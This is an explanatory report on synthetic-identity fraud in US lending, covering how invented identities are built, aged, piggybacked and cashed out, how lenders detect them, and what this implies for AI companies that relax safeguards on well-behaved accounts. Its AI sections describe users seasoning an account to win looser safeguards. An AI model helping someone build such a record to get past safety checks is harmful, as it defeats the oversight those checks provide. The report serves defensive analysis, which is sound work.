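# Lessons from synthetic-identity fraud for trust accrued by AI user accounts

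## What a synthetic identity is, and how accounts come to be trusted

Synthetic-identity fraud is a financial crime in which someone invents a person, builds a good credit record in that person's name, borrows as much as the record allows and disappears. The fraudster may pay every bill on time for months or years before the loss, and during that time the account looks like any other good customer's. The crime is most common in the United States, where lenders identify people largely by fixed personal details such as a name, a birth date and a government-issued number. Companies that run AI assistants now face a related problem, because some tighten or relax their safeguards according to what they know about an account.

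The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) illustrates the crime with an invented man called Sam, a 30-year-old copywriter who is married with two children. He has identity documents, a post-office box and social media accounts with photographs. The documents are fake, the photographs show other people or come from an image library, and his name and date of birth are invented. His Social Security number is real, but it belongs to a five-year-old child, and the fraudster found it in a data breach.

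If Sam borrows money and never repays it, probably nobody will report a crime. The child whose number Sam uses will not apply for credit for another dozen years. Fraudsters also favour the numbers of elderly, homeless, imprisoned and dead people, who seldom or never look at a credit record. The lender does lose money, but it sees only an unpaid balance and a customer who no longer answers. According to the Federal Reserve's *When Payments Fraud Wears a ‘New Face’*, the lender may be unable to tell this from a real person walking away from a debt. The usual means of detection therefore failed. Panellists at an expert meeting described in *Highlights of a Forum* (2017), by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, noted that institutions still tended to rely on victims to report the fraud, and here there may be no such victim.

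Synthetic-identity fraud hurts people, but the harm comes later and lenders don't see it. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* (2022) lists among the victims children who grow up to find their credit ruined, and businesses that went without pandemic loans because invented borrowers had taken the money. Lenders and record-keepers generally presume that the first person to establish credit under a Social Security number is its rightful holder, so a child whose number was used has to prove at eighteen that the invented borrower's debts are not theirs.

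Nobody has a good measurement of the damage. The consultancy Auriemma Group put the cost to US lenders at $6 billion for 2016, and the Boston Fed cites an estimate of $20 billion for 2020. Financial institutions reported only $182 million in related suspicious activity in 2021, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024). These figures count different things, and an institution can report only the fraud it has recognised. Still, a gap of roughly a hundredfold means either that the industry's estimates are far too high or that most of the fraud is recorded as something else.

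### Invented people, stolen identities and bad debts

The numbers were a problem partly because lenders did not agree on what to count. The Federal Reserve brought together 12 fraud experts to settle on a definition, which they finished in early 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as combining pieces of personal information into a made-up person or organisation to gain money or another advantage dishonestly. The Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* splits this into creating the identity and then using it to defraud someone. A synthetic identity is therefore the fabricated person, assembled from invented and sometimes real details, whatever its maker does with it.

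The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper distinguishes three ways of making a synthetic identity. In identity fabrication, everything is fictitious. In identity manipulation, the fraudster slightly alters a real person's details. Identity compilation mixes real details with false ones, as with Sam, who has a child's number under a made-up name. The expert group also sorted the details by whether they can establish an identity. A name, a birth date and a government number together usually single out one person. An address, a phone number or a trail of online activity cannot establish an identity, but it makes an existing one more believable, which is why somebody gave Sam photographs.

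In ordinary identity theft, by contrast, the thief pretends to be a particular living person and spends that person's credit, and the victim tends to notice and complain fairly soon. Legally, though, a synthetic identity can also involve identity theft. The U.S. *Identity Theft and Assumption Deterrence Act of 1998* made it a crime to use another person's "means of identification" without authority in order to break the law, and it lists Social Security numbers among those means. On that wording, whoever runs Sam has also stolen from the child. If an identity is wholly fabricated, with a number that the government has issued to nobody, there is no other person for the clause to protect.

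Sam is harder to tell apart from an honest borrower who defaults, because the two leave much the same record. Someone who loses a job and stops paying is a real person who meant to repay, but a lender's accounts don't show whether a borrower is real or ever intended to pay. Some institutions book a synthetic identity's unpaid balance as a fraud loss and others as an ordinary credit loss, and many decide that finding out which it was would cost more than it is worth. Auriemma put the average loss at more than $15,000 a case, which would not stand out among other bad debts.

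People who use a false identity do not always borrow dishonestly. The expert group listed "fraud for living" among the common uses of synthetic identities. In these cases, someone who cannot or will not use their own details takes a synthetic identity to get a job, a flat or a bank account, and has no intention of defaulting. A real person with genuine papers can also borrow with no plan to repay. A lender therefore needs to establish separately who someone is and how they will behave.

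### The records behind an American loan

The Social Security number is a nine-digit number that nearly every legal resident of the United States has. The government created it in 1936 solely to track workers' earnings so that it could calculate their pensions. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history in the Social Security Administration's own journal, recounts that the government needed a number because too many people shared the same name. Some agencies already used fingerprints, but the public associated those with criminals. Because almost everyone had a number, other agencies and private businesses adopted it as an unofficial national identifier. The number identifies a record but doesn't show who is quoting it, which is how a child's number could get a grown man a credit card. Many people besides the holder may be able to quote it, since data breaches exposed more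 than 446 million personal records in 2018.

Lenders use the number to look applicants up at a credit bureau, a company that collects and sells information about how people handle debt. The St. Louis Fed's *Credit Bureaus* (2017) traces the business to the late 1800s, when American merchants gave credit to customers they knew personally. A customer who failed to pay one shop could go to the next. Merchants began to keep lists of bad customers, then to sell lists of good ones, and companies grew out of the lists. The three largest, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, each hold files on more than 200 million Americans.

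A credit file, which a lender sees as a credit report, contains a person's identifying details, their loans and cards with the payment history of each, public records such as bankruptcies, and a list of who has recently viewed the file. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024) notes that the files do not cover income or assets, and that lenders supply information voluntarily, with some reporting only missed payments. The file therefore mainly describes past repayment. Lenders call a file thin when it is too short or sparse to judge its holder by. Every synthetic identity starts with no file, and the bureau opens one after the first application for credit, even if the lender rejects it.

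A scoring company uses the file to calculate a credit score, a three-digit number that represents the likelihood of default. Paying on time and having a long credit history raise the score, while using most of one's available credit lowers it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a score may remain predictive for one to two years, assuming repayment patterns do not change significantly. That assumption is reasonable for most borrowers, but not for a fraudster who plans from the start to pay on time until the credit limit is high enough and then stop.

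A cardholder can add an authorised user, who may spend on the account but owes nothing for the charges. Federal rules require lenders to consider a spouse's shared accounts. But Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, explain that lenders generally report all authorised users to the bureaus without marking which are spouses, so the scoring companies have to treat them alike. A stranger can therefore pay a cardholder to be added to an old, well-kept account and acquire its history. Avery and colleagues found that this practice, called piggybacking, can raise scores materially, most of all for people with thin or short files.

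### Three grounds for trusting an account

Lenders, online marketplaces and AI companies have to decide how far to trust people they have never met. They can use three kinds of evidence: proof of who holds the account, the account's record of conduct, and the word of someone who vouches for the holder.

A company uses a know-your-customer (KYC) check to establish that a customer is who they claim to be. American banks are legally required to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, separates two steps in the *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines. Validation confirms that the documents and details are authentic, accurate and attached to a real-life identity. Verification confirms that the applicant is the person they describe. Sam should fail validation, since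 no government record links his name and birth date to that number. He often passes because the company checks only whether the details look plausible and agree with one another. In 2019 the Social Security Administration offered to compare a name, birth date and number with its own records, but only with the number holder's written consent, on paper. According to the Federal Reserve, synthetic identities often pass KYC checks.

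A credit file is a record of conduct, and a patient fraudster can manufacture one, usually without forging anything. The fraudster takes out a small loan in the synthetic identity's name and repays it on the due date. The lender correctly reports the payment, and the credit score goes up. These entries are true, but the lender wrongly infers from them that the person who made these payments will make the next ones.

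Piggybacking shows that vouching can be bought. The fraud-detection firm ID Analytics estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities use piggybacking to build credit. Vouching still has some value as evidence, though. Avery and colleagues found that ignoring authorised-user accounts would have little effect on most people's scores but might make scoring models somewhat worse at predicting default. Most people who share a card presumably know each other, and only a minority have paid for the connection.

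Sam cannot gain the remaining ground for trust, proof of identity, just by waiting. He is no more real after ten years than on his first day, so a check with whoever issued his number should catch him just as easily. In practice, though, banks use credit reports to verify identity as well as to judge risk, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once Sam has a credit file, it serves as evidence that he exists, and his good conduct ends up substituting for the identity check he could not have passed.

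### Why an AI company might look at the account

A company that runs an AI assistant has several ways to withhold help with dangerous requests. It trains the model to refuse them, runs classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block either), and can limit the whole account. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks that may delay or stop an answer, and adds that seeing a notice of a check does not in itself mean the company has found a violation. According to guidance OpenAI published in mid-2026, an account that has recently made many risky-looking requests in biology or cybersecurity could face extra checks on all its requests for a time, whatever their subject. When another firm has built a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can block an individual user's identifier from all future requests, and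 it asks the firm to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

Screening the text of a request has limits, because people with very different aims can send the same words. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Refusing everyone would fail the researcher, but answering everyone would let a malicious user break a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. Users can explain why they are asking, but anyone can type an explanation, and Wybitul regards everything in the chat history as similarly easy to fabricate. The paper proposes, without having run a trial, that users pass an identity check or show a professional certificate before receiving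 certain categories of answer. It estimates that even requiring this for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, outlined a similar permission check for users who had passed a review, and called access control in AI an emerging area. Some companies have since set up trusted access, in which approved users meet fewer refusals on sensitive but legitimate work.

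A company that would rather not ask for documents can consult the account history, which is its own record of the account's age, past requests, flags and payments. This is better evidence than a story told in the chat, since the user cannot rewrite it. But the user chose every request in it, much as Sam's maker chose every payment. The account-wide checks that OpenAI describes treat history as a risk-raising signal, a fact that leads the company to tighten a safeguard, and few people would bother to fake a suspicious past. A trust-raising signal, which leads the company to relax a safeguard, gives a dishonest user a reason to behave well until the safeguard is relaxed. Before a lender raises a credit limit because of a clean record, or an AI company answers a question it would otherwise refuse, it has to work out what it can infer from that record about the person behind it.

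## How a synthetic identity is built, aged and cashed in

The Federal Reserve's July 2019 paper divides the life of a synthetic identity into five stages. At each stage the fraudster supplies something, and lenders and credit bureaus respond much as they would to any other customer.

| Stage | What the fraudster supplies | What lenders and bureaus do | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Creating the identity | Stolen or invented details, sometimes with forged documents | Nothing yet | A person on paper with no credit file |
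| 2. Applying for credit | An application in the new name | The lender asks a bureau, learns that there is no history and usually refuses; the bureau opens a file | A refusal and a credit file |
| 3. Applying until a lender agrees | The same details, sent to other lenders | Lenders refuse until one accepts | A first account |
| 4. Building credit | Prompt repayments, and often account histories that belong to someone else or never happened | Lenders report the accounts; the score and the credit limits rise | A good record and more to borrow |
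| 5. Busting out | Purchases up to the limit | Lenders pay the shops, send bills and eventually write off the debt | Goods and cash for the fraudster, and a debt nobody will pay |

### From a name to a credit file

The materials for a synthetic identity are cheap. The Federal Reserve reproduces the credit bureau Experian's list of prices for personal data on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. A Social Security number cost $1, and a bundle with that number, a name and account details cost $30.

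A fraudster can invent a Social Security number instead of using a living person's. Before June 2011, the first three digits indicated a state, so an invented number might contradict the applicant's story. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers at random, which protected the numbers and extended the supply but also removed this clue. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities use a randomised number. Some disreputable credit-repair firms sell nine-digit "credit privacy numbers" to people who want to escape a bad credit record, and these may be valid Social Security numbers that the government has not yet issued. A child who later receives one could start out with a stranger's credit file. Law enforcement officials consider it illegal to seek credit with such a number, whatever the buyer intends.

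The fraudster then applies for credit. Slightly more than half of fraudsters apply online, according to ID Analytics. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) reports that some go to a branch, because an applicant standing at the counter seems obviously real.

Suppose Sam applies to a lender, which sends his details to one or more bureaus. None has a file on him, so the lender typically turns him down for lack of a history. But each bureau has now received an enquiry about a man with that name, birth date and number, so it treats him as a new consumer and automatically opens a file. Bureaus do this because honest eighteen-year-olds and recent immigrants also first reach them as unknown names on an application. A bureau that ignored unknown names would never have a file on any of them.

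The next lender to check Sam's credit finds that file. Its details match his new application because they came from his previous one, so the match shows only that someone has given the same details twice. But lenders use credit reports to check identity as well as risk, so the first lender's enquiry has created part of the evidence the next lender looks for.

The fraudster keeps applying until a lender approves. Sometimes the first approval comes from a high-risk lender, which presumably charges enough to cover frequent defaults. Other identities start with secured credit, where the borrower leaves a deposit that the lender can keep if the bills go unpaid. The Federal Reserve lists secured credit among the common characteristics of synthetic identities. A lender that holds a deposit has little reason to investigate Sam closely, but if it reports his payments to the bureaus, a bank that later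 offers him an unsecured loan will rely on a credit record that comes largely from that lender.

### Seasoning

Seasoning, or ageing, means keeping an account active and in good standing to build a record that increases trust in it. The fraudster makes small purchases and pays them off on time for months or years.

As Sam's score rises, lenders offer him higher limits and more accounts, and a higher limit improves the score again because the same spending uses up less of the available credit. A $200 balance takes up 40% of a $500 limit but only 4% of a $5,000 limit, so Sam looks more prudent without changing his spending. Eventually he may receive offers without applying. The Federal Reserve warns that an automated marketing campaign can pick out a synthetic identity with a high score and send it a pre-approved offer.

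A fraudster controls an account at this stage, called a sleeper account, but still uses it as an ordinary customer would. The credit bureau TransUnion found that lenders had written off, on average, less than 30% of the probable synthetic-identity accounts in a portfolio. The Federal Reserve infers that the rest were behaving normally for the time being. Some of those accounts may never default, however. TransUnion could identify only likely synthetic identities, so its figure may include real people with unusual files and people who live under a false identity but pay their bills.

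A synthetic identity's record can extend beyond credit accounts. CU Times (2020) reported on a 2020 case in which a fraud ring allegedly gave its identities phone accounts, email accounts, shop rewards cards and library cards, all of which require little verification. Police investigators also believed that one member had inserted the identities into public databases that financial institutions use to verify applicants. If so, a lender that looked beyond the credit file would have found a second record that matched the first, but the same people had created both.

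A fraudster can also use one synthetic identity to build others. Once Sam has a good card, his maker can add newer identities to it as authorised users, and they acquire its history. The Federal Reserve notes that dozens of authorised users on a single card can be a sign of synthetic identities piggybacking on each other. The first identity is therefore the slowest to build, because later ones can start with a history the fraudster already owns, without any outsider having to agree.

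### How much piggybacking raises a score

A fraudster without a seasoned account can rent a stranger's. Avery and colleagues describe companies that emerged from 2007 to arrange this. The company finds a willing cardholder and pays them part of the customer's fee. The customer receives neither a card nor the account number, so they cannot run up charges on the cardholder's account.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. Its scores are percentile ranks from 0 to 100, so a quarter of people score 25 or less. The researchers added one imaginary authorised-user account to each of 232,467 real credit records from 2003. The account dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

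The average score rose by 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points on average, from a starting average of 37.9. For those with thin files, meaning two accounts or fewer in this study, the average rose from 44.6 to 64.0. Such a change can alter what lenders offer. Among thin-file borrowers in the subprime range, which lenders use for their riskiest customers, 46.8% moved up to near-prime and 3.6% to prime.

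People with bad records gained much less. Only 7.9% of the subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies reached near-prime. A borrowed history helps an empty credit file more than a damaged one, and a new synthetic identity has an empty file.

These figures are close to the most that piggybacking could have achieved. The researchers deliberately chose an account that was older and had a higher limit than most, and they point out that a real one could lower the customer's score if its owner stopped paying. Everyone in the sample had at least one account of their own, so the study did not test an identity whose file held only an enquiry. For ordinary authorised users, the accounts they had already been added to raised their scores by only 0.49 points on average, and the median increase was zero.

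Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, had given authorised-user accounts the same weight as any others, and it responded by revising its model to give them less. The competing VantageScore left them out altogether. Equifax said in a statement carried by insideARM, a debt-collection trade publication, that neither VantageScore nor its own Risk Score 3.0 had ever counted them.

Excluding authorised-user accounts from credit scoring hurts honest people. *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007), a law-journal note on Fair Isaac's plans, observed that parents commonly added their children to a card to help them build a history, and that the change would particularly affect wives. It cites a survey in which 61% of self-identified authorised users were women. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, thin-file authorised users lost 5.21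 points on average.

Accuracy in predicting default fell only slightly overall, from 57.1 to 57.0 on a standard measure, but it generally fell more for people with thin or short credit files. Scoring companies therefore have a hard time deciding whether to count authorised-user accounts, which are most informative about the same people whose scores a purchased account can distort most.

### The New Jersey ring

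In February 2013 federal agents arrested 13 people in four states and charged 18 in all. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* divides their method into three steps: "make up" an identity, "pump up" its credit and "run up" large debts. The ring made up more than 7,000 identities and used them to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards.

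According to the Federal Reserve, the ring combined invented personal details with Social Security numbers that the government had not issued. NPR reporter Dan Bobkoff reported that the identities came with supporting papers such as utility bills. To receive the cards, the ring maintained more than 1,800 "drop addresses", a mixture of houses, flats and post-office boxes.

The ring pumped up its credit partly through ordinary seasoning, obtaining thousands of low-limit cards and raising the limits with small purchases and regular payments. It also placed classified ads offering to pay cardholders to add its identities to their accounts. The people who answered apparently did not know what they were helping with.

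The ring sometimes used companies it controlled to fabricate a credit record instead of waiting for one to grow. It set up 80 sham companies that did little or no real trade and used them as furnishers, which are businesses that supply account information to credit bureaus. The companies reported on people who supposedly owned them or worked for them, listing credit lines that did not exist and debts that nobody had paid off. They also backdated the opening of accounts so that a new identity looked like a long-standing customer. The bureaus accepted the reports and added them to the files. Some members specialised in this work and sold invented credit lines to others who had identities to improve.

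The sham companies also helped turn the credit into cash. A shop that wants to accept cards opens an account with a merchant processor, which provides the card terminal and pays the takings into the shop's bank account. The ring's companies obtained terminals and charged the ring's own cards for sales that never took place. Several jewellery shops in the Jersey City area also put fake sales on the ring's cards and split the proceeds. When a processor noticed the fraud and closed an account, the ring created another company and applied for another terminal.

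Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, or about $8,000 a card and $29,000 an identity. The Federal Reserve says some experts speculate that the true loss was close to $1 billion. Investigators traced $60 million through 169 bank accounts. The ring spent millions on addresses and on credit reports for its synthetic identities. Bobkoff reported that the scheme lasted at least six years, while the Federal Reserve gives ten.

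Most of the defendants pleaded guilty, though prosecutors dropped the charges against a few. One of the leaders admitted conspiracy to commit bank fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Pleads Guilty*). The same judge sentenced a man from Hicksville, New York, to 63 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Long Island Man Gets More Than Five Years In Prison*, 2016) and a man from Iselin, New Jersey, to 46 months (U.S. Attorney's Office).

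### The bust-out

In a bust-out, the fraudster uses up all the credit an account has earned, with no intention of repaying, and disappears. They usually take cash advances and buy things that hold their value and sell easily, such as electronics and gold. A fraudster who waits longer can take more, but also gives lenders more time to notice the fraud.

A lender can lose more than the credit limit. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a fraudster who has already spent $20,000 on a credit line. The fraudster sends the lender a $20,000 payment from a fake bank account, or writes a fake cheque. Once the payment appears on the account, $20,000 of credit becomes available again, and the fraudster spends that too. By the time the payment bounces, the fraudster has disappeared with $40,000 in cash or goods. If the line had a $20,000 limit, the lender is owed twice what it agreed to lend.

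This works because some lenders restore the credit before the payment clears, meaning before the money arrives from the payer's bank. The delay varies between institutions. For a few days, the lender could lose the amount of the payment as well as the full credit limit. A lender could withhold the new credit until the money arrived, but honest customers who had just paid their bills would then have their cards refused.

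A bust-out can work with real people's names and a short account history. McClallen (2026), in *Trucking Company Owner Pleads Guilty to $2 Million Credit Card ‘Bust-Out’ Fraud*, described a man who opened cards in the names of nearly 100 real people in 2022 and 2023. He admitted sending payments from empty or nonexistent accounts, which temporarily restored the cards' limits, and then spending up to the limits again. Two banks lost more than $2.1 million.

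### Claiming to be a victim

A fraudster posing as Sam, the invented customer, can sometimes get the debt removed by telling the bank that someone stole Sam's identity and ran up the charges. If the bank believes the claim, it reverses the charges and reopens the credit line, which the fraudster can then spend again. Disputing the unpaid debt with a credit bureau can also keep it off Sam's file, so his good credit record survives the bust-out.

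Lenders and bureaus find these claims hard to reject because real victims of identity theft make the same ones and need a quick answer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit files, limits the time for reviewing a dispute. The Federal Reserve describes fraudsters who send so many claims at once that an institution cannot investigate them all before the deadline. Many institutions also settle small claims automatically, because an investigation would cost more than the amount claimed and would annoy legitimate customers. Fraudsters can keep their claims small enough to qualify.

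In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission stopped requiring a police report from people who claim identity theft. Experts told the Federal Reserve that this may have contributed to a rise in disputes. The rise is weak evidence of fraud, because a simpler procedure would also encourage real victims who had previously given up. The Federal Reserve doesn't estimate how many claims are made under synthetic identities.

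When a lender books the loss as an ordinary bad debt, the bureaus remove it from the file after seven years, even if the fraudster does nothing. The fraudster can then build up the same identity and bust out again. A lender that correctly records the loss as fraud can search for other accounts with the same number, name or address. Not investigating a default may save the lender money on that one account, but it can leave the identity usable.

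### A less patient scheme

A recent case from Pittsford, near Rochester, New York, involved much less preparation than the New Jersey one. The IRS's *Federal grand jury indicts Pittsford father and son* (2026) summarises an August 2026 indictment covering about 2012 to July 2024. Prosecutors allege that the two men and others attached real people's Social Security numbers to synthetic identities, rented flats to use as mailing addresses, and sent banks about 1,072 online applications for cards. The alleged loss is about $2.26 million.

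The group appears to have done hardly any seasoning. *Pittsford father and son facing multiple fraud and ID theft charges*, the U.S. Attorney's Office's account of the March 2025 complaint, describes many newly issued cards that were charged straight to their limits, almost all with no valid payment. The indictment does allege that fraudulent cheques temporarily raised the available credit, as in the Federal Reserve's example. The group allegedly used the cards in large shops and its own businesses, and used 32 of them to pay about $163,000 in property tax, which linked the invented cardholders to buildings with real owners.

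The father pleaded guilty later in August 2026, but only to misprision of a felony, knowing about a serious crime and failing to report it. He had received tax receipts showing payments from cards in other people's names, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Pittsford Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in Credit Card Scam*, 2026). His plea does not prove the charges against his son.

The New Jersey ring used unissued numbers and spent heavily on making its identities look creditworthy, whereas the Pittsford group allegedly used real numbers and relied on volume. The alleged Pittsford loss was about $2,100 per application, compared with roughly $8,000 per New Jersey card. Some of that difference must come from applications that banks rejected, but it also fits the idea that seasoning pays. The Pittsford scheme allegedly began while the New Jersey ring was still operating, so the two cases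 don't show one method replacing the other. The lack of seasoning also didn't bring the Pittsford scheme to a quick end. According to the complaint, banks had been identifying fraudulent cards in the Rochester area since January 2015, more than nine years before the alleged scheme stopped.

### What generative AI has changed

Generative AI has made the first stage easier. The New Jersey ring already had forged papers for its identities, but people with very little technical skill can now produce convincing forgeries. This is the conclusion of *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on fake identity documents (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026).

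Their main example is OnlyFake, an underground service that sold realistic fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. The documents could get past KYC checks on major platforms, and the operator, who sold more than 10,000 of them, later pleaded guilty. Experian's older price list put driving licences at $20 and American passports at $1,000 to $2,000. On those figures, licences have become only slightly cheaper and passports much cheaper, but the older list may refer to physical or genuine passports, so the passport prices may not be comparable.

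In 2024 the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate documents for bank, cheque and loan fraud. In a public demonstration in Bengaluru in 2025, an AI model produced highly realistic copies of two Indian identity cards. Das and colleagues caution that such reports vary in how much evidence they give. The demonstration shows that such forgery is possible, but none of these reports includes a count of synthetic identities that now rely on AI-made documents.

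The forgeries still have flaws, and the survey found that AI models often garble lettering in non-Latin scripts. But software does not catch the forgeries reliably. The researchers tested publicly available detection models on a type of computer-generated identity card that was new to the models, and under strict settings even the best one accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. Banks may use better commercial tools, which the test did not cover.

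A generated driving licence can help Sam pass a check that relies on a photograph of a document. It does not make his credit file older or link his name to that Social Security number in government records. His maker still has to wait, rent a stranger's credit history or find a company willing to backdate one. Cheap documents probably make more difference to how many identities a fraudster can start at once, because losing a few to rejected applications or suspicious lenders no longer wastes much money or work.

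## How lenders learned to detect synthetic identities

Lenders first looked for false identities by checking each detail on an application separately. The Social Security number used to help because its first three digits were a state code and the digits after them followed a predictable order, so a lender could estimate from the number alone where and when the government had issued it. If an applicant said he was born in Ohio in 1975 and had always lived there, a number from a batch assigned to Arizona in 2005 would not fit his account, and a number from a batch that nobody had received yet could not be his.

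This check doesn't work on Social Security numbers issued since June 2011, when assignment became random. Older numbers still follow the earlier pattern, so lenders can recognize newer ones, and the Federal Reserve lists a number issued after 2011 as a common characteristic of synthetic identities. Most American adults received their numbers before then, so a new number is a sign of possible fraud when the applicant is middle-aged. It is a weak sign because recent immigrants also have new numbers.

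After 2011, the data company LexisNexis saw a dramatic increase in new identities that first appeared through a credit bureau, including a rise of 800% in 2015. Births and immigration added people at a fairly constant rate over the same period. The increase suggests that fraudsters took advantage of randomisation, but the timing doesn't prove it, because data breaches were also supplying more stolen details in those years.

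*Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (Kurshan and Shen, 2021) describes how banks long relied on rules and thresholds, such as extra scrutiny for amounts above $10,000, and how fraudsters quickly worked them out and stayed within them. Any fixed rule has this weakness. Statistical models are harder to predict because they weigh many details together.

### Models trained on stolen identities

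A fraud model scores an application by how closely it resembles past applications that turned out to be fraudulent. To train one, a lender needs examples already labelled as fraud. Identity theft provides many such examples because victims complain. The model is therefore trained to detect the behaviour of identity thieves, who have to spend quickly before the victim notices. Someone running a synthetic identity has no victim who might notice, so they open accounts gradually and pay the bills.

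ID Analytics estimated that models built to predict ordinary identity fraud failed to flag 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. Those applicants had not been confirmed as synthetic, so the estimate shows how much two detection methods disagreed, not how accurate either was. ID Analytics also sold fraud detection, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Models designed to detect synthetic identities do better than the 5% to 15% caught by other models. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) reports that a credit union's machine-learning tool flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in a trial. But a lender also needs to know how many honest applicants such a tool flags. The software company SentiLink found synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts. If 50 of 10,000 applicants are synthetic, a tool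 that catches 85% will find about 43 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 100 honest people will make up 70% of everyone flagged. A lender can't refuse them all, so it needs further evidence to separate the two groups.

### Links between accounts

Fraudsters who run many identities tend to reuse details and devices. A lender can look for this by treating its accounts as a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share something, such as a Social Security number, a postal address, a phone number, an authorised user or the device that sent the application.

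Here is an invented example with five accounts at one bank.

| Account | What a reviewer sees in the file | What it has in common with another account |
|---|---|---|
| A | A card open for three years, with every bill paid | Same phone number as B |
| B | A car loan with six payments on time | Same postal address as C |
| C | A small secured card with a low balance | Application from the same device as D |
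| D | A current account with regular deposits | Same internet connection as E |
| E | A new card and a good credit score | Authorised user on A's card |

The five accounts form a closed ring, each linked to two others, but the ring is visible only in the full graph. A reviewer who opened one file alone would see nothing suspicious, because each link could be innocent. A and B could be a couple, B and C could be tenants in the same building, and C and D could both have used a library computer.

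An example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that one in 200 such groups is the work of a fraudster, and that each link is four times as common among a fraudster's accounts as among honest customers'. A lender looking at one file sees only two links, which multiply the odds of fraud by 16 and raise its probability from 0.5% to about 7%. All five links multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 84%.

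This calculation assumes that the links arise independently, but often they don't. A family of five may share an address, a phone and a computer because they live together, so their links deserve much less weight. For this reason, the Federal Reserve suggests looking for authorised users who appear on several accounts without a common surname or city.

A graph is also useful after a bank discovers a fraud. If A defaults and the bank finds that A never existed, it can investigate the other four before they default too. The Federal Reserve notes that fraudsters generally open several accounts for an identity at the same institution, and that when one busts out, the others are likely to follow at around the same time. If a bank's card and car-loan departments don't share records, the card department may write off its account without warning the car-loan department.

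The obvious way for fraudsters to adapt is to stop reusing details, but that costs money. The New Jersey ring paid for more than 1,800 addresses, yet it had over 7,000 identities, or nearly four per address on average. Kurshan and Shen see this reuse as an opportunity for graph methods, since criminal organisations profit by repeating what works.

Fraudsters can also spread their accounts across banks, so that no single bank has enough of the graph to detect them. One service provider told the Federal Reserve that it looks for links to known synthetic identities across hundreds of institutions. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law that also covers money laundering, lets banks share some customer information with each other. But some banks are unsure what information they can share under the law's protection, and they worry about privacy, their reputations and helping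 competitors.

### Records too short for the person

Another check compares the length of a record with the age of the person it describes. The Federal Reserve's example is a 40-year-old applicant with a six-month credit file. Most people have borrowed by 40, and they have older records too, including a birth record and often a driving licence. A synthetic identity is more likely to first appear in a credit application. Lenders can also compare age with records outside the credit file. The Federal Reserve suggests being suspicious of a 50-year-old whose email address has been active for only six months and who has no active account more than five years old.

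An unusually short credit file is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because immigrants and people recently released from prison have short files too. Fraudsters can also avoid suspicion by matching the file to the identity's age. A short file is normal for an invented 19-year-old. For an older identity, they can buy years of history by piggybacking or, as the New Jersey ring did, report backdated accounts through a sham company.

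Lenders responded by looking for evidence of an applicant's life outside the credit system. According to FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*, the credit bureau TransUnion found that traits in public data can help expose synthetic identities when they open an account. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, recommended comparing several sources, such as Social Security and motor vehicle records. This works only if the sources are independent. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the verification company ChainIT, points out that two vendors repeating the same error do not amount to two confirmations. If both vendors bought their data from a bureau that learned of Sam from his own application, a lender that consults both still has only the information Sam's creator supplied.

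### Asking the agency that issued the number

The Social Security Administration (SSA) knows which name and birth date belong to each number, and Sam's maker cannot alter its records by paying bills. SSA has long sold businesses a service that checks details against those records, called the Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service. The Federal Reserve dates its introduction to 2008, although GAO says SSA has run it since 2002. A subscriber submits a name, number and birth date and learns whether the combination matches, but the number's holder has to sign a paper form first. The process usually took several days, so an online lender that approved applications within minutes could hardly use it.

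In 2018 Congress ordered SSA to build a faster system, and in June 2020 the agency launched an electronic version, known as eCBSV. The applicant can consent electronically, and the lender gets a "yes" or "no" in real time, along with a notice if the number's holder has died. Sam should now fail the check immediately, because his number belongs to a child with another name. A number that SSA has never issued should fail too.

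A "yes" means only that the name, Social Security number and birth date belong together. SSA's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)*, filed with the White House budget office in 2026, states that a match does not prove that people are who they claim to be. A thief who submits a living person's real details will get a "yes". Experts told the Federal Reserve in 2020 that they expected fraudsters to move toward combining a real person's details with the fraudster's own address and phone number. For lenders, that would still be some progress, since a real victim may notice and complain.

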